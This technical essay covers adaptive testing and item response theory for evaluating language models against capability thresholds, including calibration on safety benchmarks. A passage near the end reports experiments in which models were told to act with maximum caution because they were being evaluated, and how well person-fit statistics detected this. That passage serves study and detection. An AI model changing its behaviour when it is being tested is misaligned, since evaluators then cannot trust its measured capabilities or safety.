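Content requirements can spread out item difficulties in fixed tests too. Suppose ten of the 40 items in a nursing exam must cover medication, and the only medication items in the bank are two logits below the cut. If the other 30 items are at the cut and every item has a = 2, the information at the cut falls from 40 to 30.7, and the standard error rises by 14%.

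The loss of precision is modest, but nearly everyone at the cut answers the ten medication items correctly, so those items supply only 2% of the information there. Although the exam includes medication, its result hardly depends on knowledge of it. Writing medication items at the level of the cut recovers the lost precision and makes the result depend more on medication knowledge.

If medication is a requirement in its own right, it needs a separate test with its own pass mark. The Dutch language exam works this way, with separate exams for listening, speaking, reading and writing. But each decision needs enough items of its own. Ten medication items exactly at their cut would give a standard error of 0.32 logits, twice that of the 40-item exam.

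Limiting exposure, the number of people who see an item, also requires a broader set of items, because forms with no items in common have to divide the few steep items at the cut. Suppose a bank has 40 items at the cut with a = 2 and plenty with a = 1, and the test maker needs two 40-item forms with no items in common. Dividing the steep items equally gives each form 25 units of information at the cut instead of 40, and a standard error of 0.20 logits instead of 0.16. A separate test wouldn't help, because it would draw on the same bank. The test maker has to write more steep items or accept the lower precision.

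For adaptive tests, Chang and Ying (1999), in *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, proposed using items with low discrimination early and saving the highly discriminating (steep) ones for later. In their simulations this evened out item use without making the ability estimates less efficient. The 2.4/d rule suggests why so little precision can be lost: early in the test the ability estimate may be off by a logit or more, and at that distance a steep item has little or no advantage. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, note that the method can leave too many steep items unused at the end, when the estimate is good enough to benefit from them. They recovered precision by drawing more items from the steepest groups.

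## Choosing items during the test

A fixed form has to be long enough to classify examinees close to the cut, even though a few items would be enough for many of the others. In computerized adaptive testing, a computer chooses each examinee's items from a calibrated bank during the test and checks after each answer whether to continue. Examinees clearly above or below the cut can then finish early, while those near it get more items.

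### The adaptive loop

The computer works through a loop:

1. Estimate the examinee's ability from the answers so far.
2. Choose the most informative unused item.
3. Score the answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the results meet the stopping rule. Otherwise return to step 2.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite until the examinee has passed at least one item and failed at least one, so the computer can start from an assumed distribution of abilities.

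Adaptive tests usually choose the item that is most informative at the current ability estimate. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models in* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models this way, using a bank of 2,815 medical questions calibrated on human examinees. Each test stopped when the standard error fell to 0.316, which took 37 items on average. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the whole bank.

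Some models needed only 23 items, but the strongest, o1, needed 73. It answered 90% of them correctly, whereas an adaptive test with enough hard items would keep its pass rate between about 50% and 70%. The bank probably had too few items at o1's level. The paper reports that the short tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. That is hard to believe, because several neighbouring models were within 0.02 of each other on the ability scale and the standard errors were around 0.3.

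Stopping at a fixed standard error makes sense for ranking, but it ignores the cut. If the pass mark had been at 0, o1's result would have been clear long before the 73rd item. Lunz, in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, describes a certification exam that stops once the ability estimate is 1.5 standard errors above or below the pass point, which Lunz equates with over 90% confidence. A single estimate would be that far off in the wrong direction about 7% of the time. But the computer checks after every item, and each check is another chance to stop on a misleading run of answers, so the true error rate near the cut is higher.

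### The sequential probability ratio test

In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald published a stopping rule that allows for repeated checking, the sequential probability ratio test. He developed it for quality control. Eggen (1998), in *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, describes how to use it for a pass–fail exam:

1. Choose two abilities, one a distance δ below the cut and one δ above it. The range between them is the indifference zone, where the test maker accepts either decision.
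2. Choose the acceptable chance α of passing someone at the lower ability, and the acceptable chance β of failing someone at the upper one.
3. After each answer, calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the answers so far at the upper ability divided by their probability at the lower one.
4. Pass the examinee if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, fail the examinee if it drops to β/(1 − α), and otherwise give another item.
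5. At the maximum test length, choose the decision whose boundary is closer on a logarithmic scale.

Under local independence, each answer multiplies the ratio by a number that depends only on that item. Suppose every item has a = 1 and is exactly at the cut, δ is half a logit, and both error rates are 5%. The boundaries are then 19 and 1/19. An examinee at the upper ability passes each item 62% of the time and one at the lower ability 38% of the time, so a pass multiplies the ratio by 1.65 and a fail divides it by 1.65. Since 1.65 to the sixth power is about 20, just past the boundary of 19, the test ends when the numbers of passes and fails differ by six.

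The ratio therefore follows a random walk, and we can calculate the average length exactly if there is no maximum.

| Examinee's distance from the cut (logits) | Average number of items | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | either decision is acceptable |
| 0.5 | 22 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 13 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8 | under 0.001% |

A fixed test would have to give everyone about 45 items to match the sequential test's error rate half a logit from the cut. The sequential test is shorter on average, even for examinees exactly at the cut. About a quarter of those examinees would need more than 45 items, though, so real exams set a maximum length.

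A narrower indifference zone makes the test much longer. If δ is a quarter of a logit, the required lead doubles to twelve, and the average length at the cut quadruples to 144 items.

### Items at the estimate or at the cut

The likelihood ratio compares only two abilities, both near the cut. An item changes the ratio a lot if people at those two abilities have very different chances of passing it, so the item's curve must be steep at the cut. An item with a = 1 and a difficulty three logits above the cut has pass rates of 7.6% and 2.9% at the two abilities in the example. Nearly everyone near the cut fails it, and a fail changes the ratio by only 5%.

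Selecting the item with the most information at the cut therefore suits the sequential test. It is also simple, because the test maker can rank the bank once, as for a fixed form. Eggen points out that in the two-parameter model the answers affect the likelihood ratio only through the weighted score Σa·u. The computer never has to estimate ability, and only the length of the test adapts to the examinee.

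A stopping rule based on a confidence interval around the ability estimate, like the one Lunz describes, works best with items matched to the examinee's ability rather than to the cut score. The interval's width depends on the information at the examinee's ability, so these items narrow it fastest.

For examinees near the cut, the two selection rules choose almost the same items because the ability estimate is close to the cut. The rules can differ early in the test, when the estimate is imprecise. After four items with discrimination a = 1, the standard error of the estimate is at least one logit.

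Even for examinees further from the cut, the sequential test gains about as much from an item at the cut as from one at the examinee's own level. An examinee one logit above the cut passes an item at the cut 73% of the time, compared with 50% for someone at the cut. The same examinee passes an item at their own level 50% of the time, compared with 27% for someone at the cut. The gap is 23 percentage points in both cases. The likelihood ratio's average movement is roughly proportional to this gap, so both items bring the test towards a decision at about the same speed. An item halfway between the examinee and the cut does slightly better, with a gap of 24 points.

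### What the comparisons found

The difference has been small in simulations. Eggen simulated 5,000 examinees taking items from a real bank of 250 mathematics items, which Dutch adult education used to place students in courses. Every test used the sequential rule, with one cut and at most 40 items. Suen (2022), in *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules in Multi-category Computerized*, simulated tests with two or three cuts and up to 50 items, drawn from invented banks of 300 items that examinees could answer correctly by guessing. In Suen's study, selection "at the cut" means at the cut nearest to the current estimate.

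| Simulation | Selected at the estimate | Selected at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Eggen, error rates of 5% | 16.0 items, 95.6% correct | 16.3 items, 94.7% correct |
| Eggen, error rates of 7.5% | 14.9 items, 95.0% correct | 14.0 items, 95.2% correct |
| Eggen, error rates of 10% | 13.2 items, 94.9% correct | 12.7 items, 94.8% correct |
| Suen, sequential rule | 27.1 items, 90.8% correct | 26.0 items, 91.1% correct |
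| Suen, average of eight stopping rules | 22.8 items, 90.3% correct | 22.3 items, 90.8% correct |

Eggen found a slight advantage to choosing items at the cut score, except at the strictest error rates. About 95% of decisions were correct even when the test maker allowed a 10% error rate, because that limit applies at the edges of the indifference zone and about four-fifths of the simulated examinees were farther from the cut.

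*A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test in a between-item grid* reports a larger saving, citing work by Judith Spray and Mark Reckase that found choosing items at the cut score saves about 16.7% of items with equal accuracy. But Suen criticises their 1994 comparison for not reporting accuracy at all. One of its stopping rules assumed normally distributed abilities centred on 0, which delayed decisions about strong examinees when the cut was at 1 and could fail weak ones after a single wrong answer. I would not rely on a saving of a sixth without knowing how many of those quick decisions were right.

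By contrast, Bergstrom and Gershon (1992), in *Comparison of Item Targeting Strategies for Pass/Fail Computer Adaptive Tests*, concluded that a pass–fail test is most efficient when its items are targeted at the examinee's ability, provided the test is long enough. They tested 86 medical technology students using Rasch's model, with a stopping rule that required a set level of confidence in the decision. For students near the pass point, they found that the ability-targeted test was about as precise as one targeted at the pass point, which fits the theory, since the two tests would contain nearly the same items.

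The stopping rule explains much of this disagreement. Suen describes a 2009 simulation by Thompson that tested both selection rules with each stopping rule. Selection at the estimate worked better with the confidence interval, and selection at the cut worked better with the sequential test. Bergstrom and Gershon's conclusion is therefore reasonable for their kind of exam, though 86 students are too few to detect a difference of an item or less.

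Eggen and Suen got different results when they simulated tests with two cuts and chose items at the cut nearest to the current estimate. In Eggen's simulation with 5% error rates, this was the worst method. It needed 21.8 items for 87.0% correct decisions, while selection at the estimate needed 16.7 items for 89.9%. Eggen attributes this to early estimates often being closer to the wrong cut. In Suen's simulation, the method did as well as the others, possibly because of the items. If we ignore guessing, an item of average steepness in Suen's banks, placed at one of the two cuts, keeps about 60% of its information at the other, so choosing the wrong cut would do little harm.

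Once the test maker has decided to select items at the cut, the exact formula hardly matters. Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio*, compared three formulas on 100,000 simulated examinees, with items from six forms of the ACT mathematics test. One formula was information at the cut, and the other two measured how well an item separates the ends of the indifference zone. With a cut at −0.32 and δ = 0.20, the three formulas needed 64.7 to 65.7 items and classified 94.5% or 94.6% of examinees correctly. None of them used the examinee's estimated ability, so the study does not show whether it is better to select items at the estimate or at the cut.

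### What affects test length more than the selection rule

The position of the cut mattered far more in the same study. Moving it from −0.32 to 1.79 reduced the average test length from about 65 items to about 6. Abilities were normally distributed around 0, so most examinees were close to the lower cut and far from the higher one. Accuracy at the higher cut was 99.1%, but failing all examinees without a test would have classified 96% of them correctly.

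Suen's results show the same effect. When abilities clustered around one of two cuts, tests averaged 28.5 items and classified 77.5% of examinees correctly. When abilities clustered well above both cuts, tests averaged 15.1 items and classified 98.2% correctly.

In Suen's study, widening the indifference zone from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.4 reduced the average test length from 31.2 to 15.4 items and lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 89.4%. Tests were also 2.4 items shorter and 1.4 percentage points more accurate when the bank's item difficulties clustered around the middle of the scale, where the cuts were, than when they were spread from −3 to 3. The clustered bank did better even when the computer selected items at the examinee's estimated ability, because examinees far from the cuts finish quickly and need few very easy or very hard items.

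Changing the stopping rule can shorten a test more than changing the selection rule. The generalized likelihood ratio test replaces one of the two fixed abilities with the examinee's estimated ability once that estimate is outside the indifference zone. This shortened Suen's tests from an average of 26.2 items to 22.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding a rule that stops the test when further items are unlikely to change the decision cut the average to 18.6 items, but accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.6%.

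Selecting items at the cut weakens test security because everyone gets the same items in the same order. Lin and Spray reduced this overlap by having the computer pick each item at random from a group of five with similar rank. At the cut of −0.32 and δ = 0.20, this raised the average test length from about 65 to 101 items, with no real change in accuracy.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Researchers who test language models usually want to compare models or follow one model's progress, so selection at the estimate is the natural choice. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to track models during training. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six public benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, using the answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at different stages of training, with 61 to 94 saved versions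 of each. For each version, the computer repeatedly chose the item with the most information at the current estimate, up to a fixed number of items.

The researchers also tested random sets of items, scored either by percentage correct or by estimated ability, to separate the effect of item selection from the effect of scoring. The table gives the averages for 50 items per benchmark.

| Measure | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
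|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Up-and-down movement of the score during training (lower is better) | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Correlation between training progress and score (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Estimating ability instead of counting correct answers accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection for most of the reduction in noise. With 500 items, the error in predicted rank was 8.3 for adaptive items and 8.4 for random items scored by ability, but the adaptive scores fluctuated less than half as much.

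The adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled items. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 of them, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so they give little information and the computer rarely chooses them.

In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

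### Adapting the method to a threshold

To decide whether a model is above a capability threshold, a developer would have to change several parts of this procedure. They would have to place the threshold on the ability scale and have the computer select the items that give the most information there. Every model would start with the same items, so those items would have to stay out of training data. The developer would also replace the standard-error rule with a sequential test and judge the method by its share of correct decisions, because a method that predicts ranks better may not make better decisions at the threshold.

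The two error rates could also differ. Suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance of placing a model below the threshold when it is at the upper edge of the indifference zone, and a 10% chance of placing it above when it is at the lower edge. With the items from the earlier example, the test would place a model above the threshold once passes outnumbered fails by five, and below it once fails outnumbered passes by nine.

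A test like this would give only a very rough estimate of how far a model is from the threshold. A model two logits below the threshold would fail 88% of the items, so the test would end after about 12 items, when fails outnumbered passes by nine. A developer who also wants to track progress towards the threshold could run a separate test that selects items at the model's estimated ability.

Calibrating the benchmark could be a harder problem. Hofmann and colleagues warn that items none of the 102 calibration models answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. If the cut score is above the ability of all those models, the items that matter most for the decision are likely to be in this group. The computer would then have no sound basis for choosing between them, and the developer could not tell which are close to the cut.

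## Estimating item difficulty and discrimination from AI models' answers

A test maker can rank items by their information at the cut only after estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination. Calibration is the estimation of these parameters from the answers of a group of respondents. If the test maker already knew everyone's ability, it would be enough to plot each item's passes and fails against ability and fit a logistic curve. But the abilities have to come from the same answers. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, handles this in four steps:

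1. Assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and start with rough guesses for the item parameters.
2. For each respondent, calculate how probable each ability is, given the answers and the current item parameters.
3. Spread each respondent along the ability scale according to those probabilities, and fit each item's curve to the resulting passes and fails.
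4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters stop changing.

The first step also sets the scale. Zero is the average ability of the calibration group, and one unit is that group's standard deviation, so calibrating the same item on a different group can give it different parameters.

### How many respondents calibration needs

A respondent gives a²P(1 − P) units of information about an item's difficulty, the same amount the item gives about the respondent's ability. The information about the item's discrimination is (θ − b)²P(1 − P), which is zero when ability equals difficulty and largest when they are about 2.4/a logits apart. The respondents who are best for estimating difficulty therefore give no information about discrimination, a result that *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) credits to Martha Stocking.

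The table gives the standard errors for an item of average difficulty in the best case, where the test maker knows the respondents' abilities exactly.

| Respondents | Error in b, if a = 1 | Error in a, if a = 1 | Error in a, if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 170 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Steeper items need more respondents to estimate their discrimination, a, with the same error, as *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) also found in simulations. High-stakes tests often require hundreds of responses per item, according to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026).

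When abilities are unknown, small samples give much worse estimates than the table suggests. Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated tests of 20 items whose true discriminations were between 1 and 2. With 40 examinees and no missing answers, estimation failed in more than half of the simulated tests. Where it succeeded, the largest estimated discrimination in a test averaged 5.77, which would overstate the peak information of an item with a = 2 about eightfold. With 200 examinees, that average fell to 2.64.

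The ability estimates were far less affected. Their correlation with the true abilities was 0.91 for 40 examinees and 0.92 for 200. A badly calibrated test can therefore rank respondents well even when its reported precision is very misleading.

### Thousands of items and fewer than 200 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describe their work as the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They collected one answer per item from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. Five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover needless refusals of harmless requests, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. A model passes an item by giving the response the benchmark rewards, so ability here means a tendency to give such responses. After removing items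 with the same result for every model, they had 5,067 left, and so about 10,000 parameters to estimate.

With so few respondents, for some items every model above a certain ability happens to pass and every model below it fails. The fit then keeps improving as the discrimination a grows, so the estimate of a increases without limit. To see how much of the measured discrimination was real, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests.

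The researchers then regularized the calibration by adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, which raised retention to 68% and 76%. Because information depends on the square of the discrimination, that still leaves only about 46% and 58% of the peak information that the first half's estimates implied. Estimates from the full set of models should be somewhat more stable, since each half had fewer than 100 models.

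Statistical criteria conflict on whether to estimate a separate discrimination for each item at this scale. A likelihood-ratio test and AIC favour separate discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favours equal discriminations on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the conflict to BIC's penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. However, estimation error accounts for part of that spread, and the likelihood-ratio test is unreliable with hundreds of extra parameters and about 170 respondents. The items very probably differ in discrimination, but the estimates for individual items are rough.

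The models also resemble one another. Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google made 88 of the 192, and many are sizes or versions of the same system. Calibration treats respondents as independent, but models trained on similar data may tend to get the same items right or wrong for reasons other than ability. If 170 models came in families of ten, and answers within a family had a correlation of just 0.1 beyond what ability explains, they would provide about as much information as 89 independent models. But even pairs of models whose abilities a 40-item test could not tell apart typically disagreed on about 1,050 items.

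Other sources of calibration data have their own problems:

- **Probabilities instead of passes.** In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, not just whether it passes, allows equally precise calibration with fewer models. Developers of closed models often do not publish these probabilities.
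- **The text of the item.** *Learning Item Embeddings* trains a network to predict parameters for new items that nobody has answered. The prediction has to hold for items unlike those in the training set, which is a risk if the items at the cut are harder than any calibrated so far.
- **Human answers.** According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty but not its level. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, difficulties estimated from ten language models were systematically too low.

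Hofmann and colleagues raised the problem of items that every calibration model fails, and none of these methods fully solves it. Both safety studies drop items on which all the models get the same result. This does no harm when comparing existing models, but it removes the items most likely to be near a threshold that no model has reached.

### Short tests that reproduce the full score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to find out how many abilities the eight benchmarks measure. They took the estimated abilities of 134 models on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying factors that could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

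For each factor, they built a fixed 25-item test from items that were informative across the whole range of models. They calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest, over 20 random splits. The random tests had the same number of items from each benchmark.

| Factor | Error in the full score, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
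|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Item selection helped with the first two factors but made almost no difference to the third. Adaptive tests of about ten items also had errors 18–34% lower than random tests on three individual benchmarks. By 50 items, random selection did as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

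In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the Fluid Benchmarking method to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and measured how well a short test reproduced the held-out models' ranking on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models for calibration | Items in full | Items in short test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
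|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 72 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 67 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 67 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 19 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 19 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The saving on AIR-Bench is large, but random items did as well as adaptive ones there once about 50 were used. On SafetyBench, random items did much better than adaptive ones. The scoring method does not explain this gap, because random items also reached 0.97 when scored by estimated ability. The gap probably arose because, with 19 models and more than 11,000 items, many of the items with the highest estimated discrimination ranked high by chance.

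Spagliardi and colleagues also report that estimated ability separates models whose raw scores are bunched near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread occurs because the ability scale stretches near a perfect score, where estimates are imprecise. If every item had discrimination a = 1, a test on which a model gave one unsafe answer in 1,000 would provide only about one unit of information about its ability, so the standard error would be about one logit.

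Both studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark across all the models, not by its precision at a cut. Suppose a model's full score for refusal strictness is 0.05 above a cut. If the errors are normally distributed, the 25-item test would put the model on the wrong side about one time in seven, and the random test about one time in five. Items chosen for that cut should classify models near it more accurately, though they might rank the other models less accurately.

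Whether a saturated suite is still useful also depends on which of the two aims it serves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, fitted the two-parameter model to 24 language models' answers on a suite of proof tasks. They argue that a suite is still useful when its top two or three models score 95%, as long as it separates the others. This is true for ranking a broad field, but the models being judged against a capability threshold are usually the top few.

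### Choosing the steepest items exploits chance

An item's estimated discrimination is its true discrimination plus some error, so picking the items with the highest estimates favours those whose discrimination was overestimated. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas describe adaptive testing as a problem of choosing the best subset of many variables, where selection tends to exploit estimation error.

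Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, all at the cut and all with a = 1. With 170 respondents, the estimates of a have a standard error of about 0.20. The 25 highest estimates will average about 1.47, although those items are no better than the others. The test maker will calculate 13.6 units of information at the cut when the test has 6.25, and a standard error of 0.27 logits when it is really 0.40. In a second sample, these items would keep about 68% of their estimated discrimination, the same share as the regularized items from AdvBench. Keeping 68% therefore does not show that the chosen items are steeper than the rest. The comparisons with random items on held-out models are better evidence.

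In a sequential test, the same mistake makes the test stop too soon. If the computer uses a = 1.5 for items whose true value is a = 1, the test in the previous section's example ends when passes and fails differ by four instead of six. A model half a logit from the cut would then get the wrong result 12% of the time, though the test maker set the limit at 5%.

Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, measured how calibration error affects ability estimates. They simulated a bank of 300 items, calibrated it with 100, 300 or 500 responses per item, and gave adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items to examinees at 13 levels of ability. Ignoring calibration error biased the estimates by up to 40% of the standard deviation of ability. The bias was largest with 100 responses per item and at the extremes of the scale. A cut score far above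 the average calibration model's ability would be at one of those extremes.

A fully Bayesian method removed up to 84% of the bias. It keeps thousands of plausible values for each item's parameters from the calibration, rather than treating the parameters as known, and averages over them when choosing items and estimating ability. The calibration used a hierarchical model, in which each item's estimates also draw on data from the other items. König, Spoden and Frey (2022) had tested that approach for small samples in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*.

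The problem matters more in some item banks than in others. In a quality-of-life questionnaire, *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* finds a correlation of 0.82 between items' estimated discriminations and their standard errors, so the items that seemed most discriminating also tended to have the least certain estimates. But penalising the items with the highest estimates would hardly have changed their ranking. A simple safeguard is to choose items using half of the models and calculate the test's information from parameters estimated on the other half.

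### Abilities, steps and attempts that are not independent

Everything so far assumes that one ability explains the correlations between items, but the safety benchmarks violate this assumption. The abilities measured by HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Each correlated at about −0.7 with the ability measured by OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on the first two benchmarks by refusing more of everything. The number of abilities is less certain than the 77% figure suggests, because some criteria favoured two factors over three, but every comparison rejected a one-factor model.

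When abilities are negatively correlated, an average of the benchmarks loses much of its meaning. Before averaging eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that it counted refusals, as the other seven did. The rank correlation between scores on 25 random items and the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their item-selection methods achieved. If a capability threshold requires several skills together, a single score would also let strength in one skill compensate for the lack of another.

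A second problem is that steps in the same task can depend on each other. If an AI model has to break into a server before it can copy a file from it, failing the first step guarantees failing the second. Suppose a test has eight tasks of five steps each, and every step is scored as an item with a = 1 and its difficulty at the cut score. Counted as 40 independent items, the steps give 10 units of information. If steps in the same task have a correlation of 0.5 among equally able models, the 40 steps give only as much information as about 13 independent items, and the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.55 logits.

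One remedy is to score each task as a single item. Another is to fit a testlet model, which adds a separate effect for each group of related items. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits such a model to language models that grade short answers. It also describes a useful check for small samples, which is to simulate data from the fitted model, refit the model to that data, and see whether the new estimates match the original parameters.

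Violations of local independence seem to be rare on short questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, the correlation between the answers to two items after subtracting what ability predicts. The average Q3 was close to zero on every benchmark, and on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag only about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20. These results are only weak evidence about long tasks that an AI model carries out with software tools, which Spagliardi and colleagues leave to future work.

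When few models have taken the test, the check for local independence can wrongly flag unrelated items. With 48 respondents, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.14, so roughly one pair in twelve exceeds 0.20 by chance. To account for this, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) simulates data in which local independence holds exactly and flags only the pairs whose Q3 exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

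Repeated attempts at an item help estimate how often a particular model passes it. But a model may be unusually good or bad at that item for its ability, and more attempts do not average that out. If attempts at an item have a correlation of 0.5 among equally able models, 20 attempts give as much information as single attempts at 1.9 different items, and even unlimited attempts would give only as much as two. Ten items attempted 20 times each therefore count as about 19 items, not 200.

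Repeated attempts can also show whether an item behaves as the theory requires, with a pass rate that never falls as capability rises. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats the passes as binomial counts and flags items whose pass rates do not fit this pattern. A single attempt can be noisy. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, the scored results typically changed on 2.8% of the items in one benchmark and on 25% in another, where a small difference in wording could change the automatic judge's verdict.

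### Item parameters that change with later models

Developers calibrate items on existing models to test future ones. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters describe the items only for the models in the study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their short tests may not remain informative for later models. Psychometricians have methods for finding items that behave differently in different groups, but the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes their use across families of AI models as still at an early stage.

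An item can become easier for a model if the item was in its training data. Suppose a test has 40 items with a = 1, all exactly at the cut, and a pass mark of 20. A new model one logit below the cut should answer about 11 items correctly and reach the pass mark well under 1% of the time. If ten of the items were in its training data and it has learned their answers, it answers about 18 correctly and reaches the pass mark 27% of the time. The test's calculated standard error would not reveal this.

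Person-fit statistics can catch some cases, because they measure how improbable a pattern of answers is at the estimated ability. For example, a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to behave with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items. It flagged 35% of the runs in which a model changed on all of them, since the answers then look like those of an honest test-taker with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of those runs, but this requires an estimate from when the model behaved normally.

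### Whose theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that item response theory assumes a particular theory of capability, in which a hidden quantity θ produces the answers, so it is not a neutral way to make evaluations more efficient. A developer who switches from percentages to ability estimates therefore changes what a higher score means, perhaps without noticing.

Their second point is that theories developed for people treat errors as random, but AI models also make systematic ones. A small change in a question's wording, the instructions or the settings can shift a model's results in a consistent direction. Benchmarks usually contain one wording of each question, often from the same few writers, so these shifts may not cancel out. If the wording makes every item half a logit harder for one model, that has the same effect as misplacing the cut by half a logit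 for that model. Going from 40 items to 400 would reduce the standard error from 0.32 logits to 0.10 but would not reduce the half-logit shift.

The same paper contains the main reply to the first point. Percentages also depend on a theory, because averaging scores relies on the assumptions that all items are equally informative and that errors even out. The objection is therefore a reason to state one's assumptions, for which Jo and Wilson propose a standard card, but not a reason to go back to percentages. In their trial with seven small language models, the two approaches mostly ranked the models in the same order.

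Another reply is that evaluators can test the assumptions of item response theory, such as pass rates that rise with ability, uncorrelated residuals and stable parameters, while a percentage score alone offers no such check. Passing these checks would show only that the items measure something consistently. Jo and Wilson also discuss the view that a benchmark should above all predict real-world outcomes, and they agree that interpretable scores cannot replace such predictions. For a capability threshold, someone still has to connect θ to what a model could do outside the test. One approach is to tie each task's difficulty to something measured separately, as the AI evaluation organisation METR does with the time that human experts need.

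## Precision along METR's time-horizon scale

METR, a non-profit, measures AI models on a scale of human working time. A task that takes a skilled person two hours is at two hours on this scale. Tasks that every existing model fails can therefore still have different positions, whereas estimating their difficulty from AI models' answers could not separate them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

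### How METR calculates a horizon

1. People with relevant experience attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of a pass from the logarithm of the task's length.
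4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A fivefold gap means that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of passing by about 0.6. At that slope, a model that passes half of two-hour tasks passes about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

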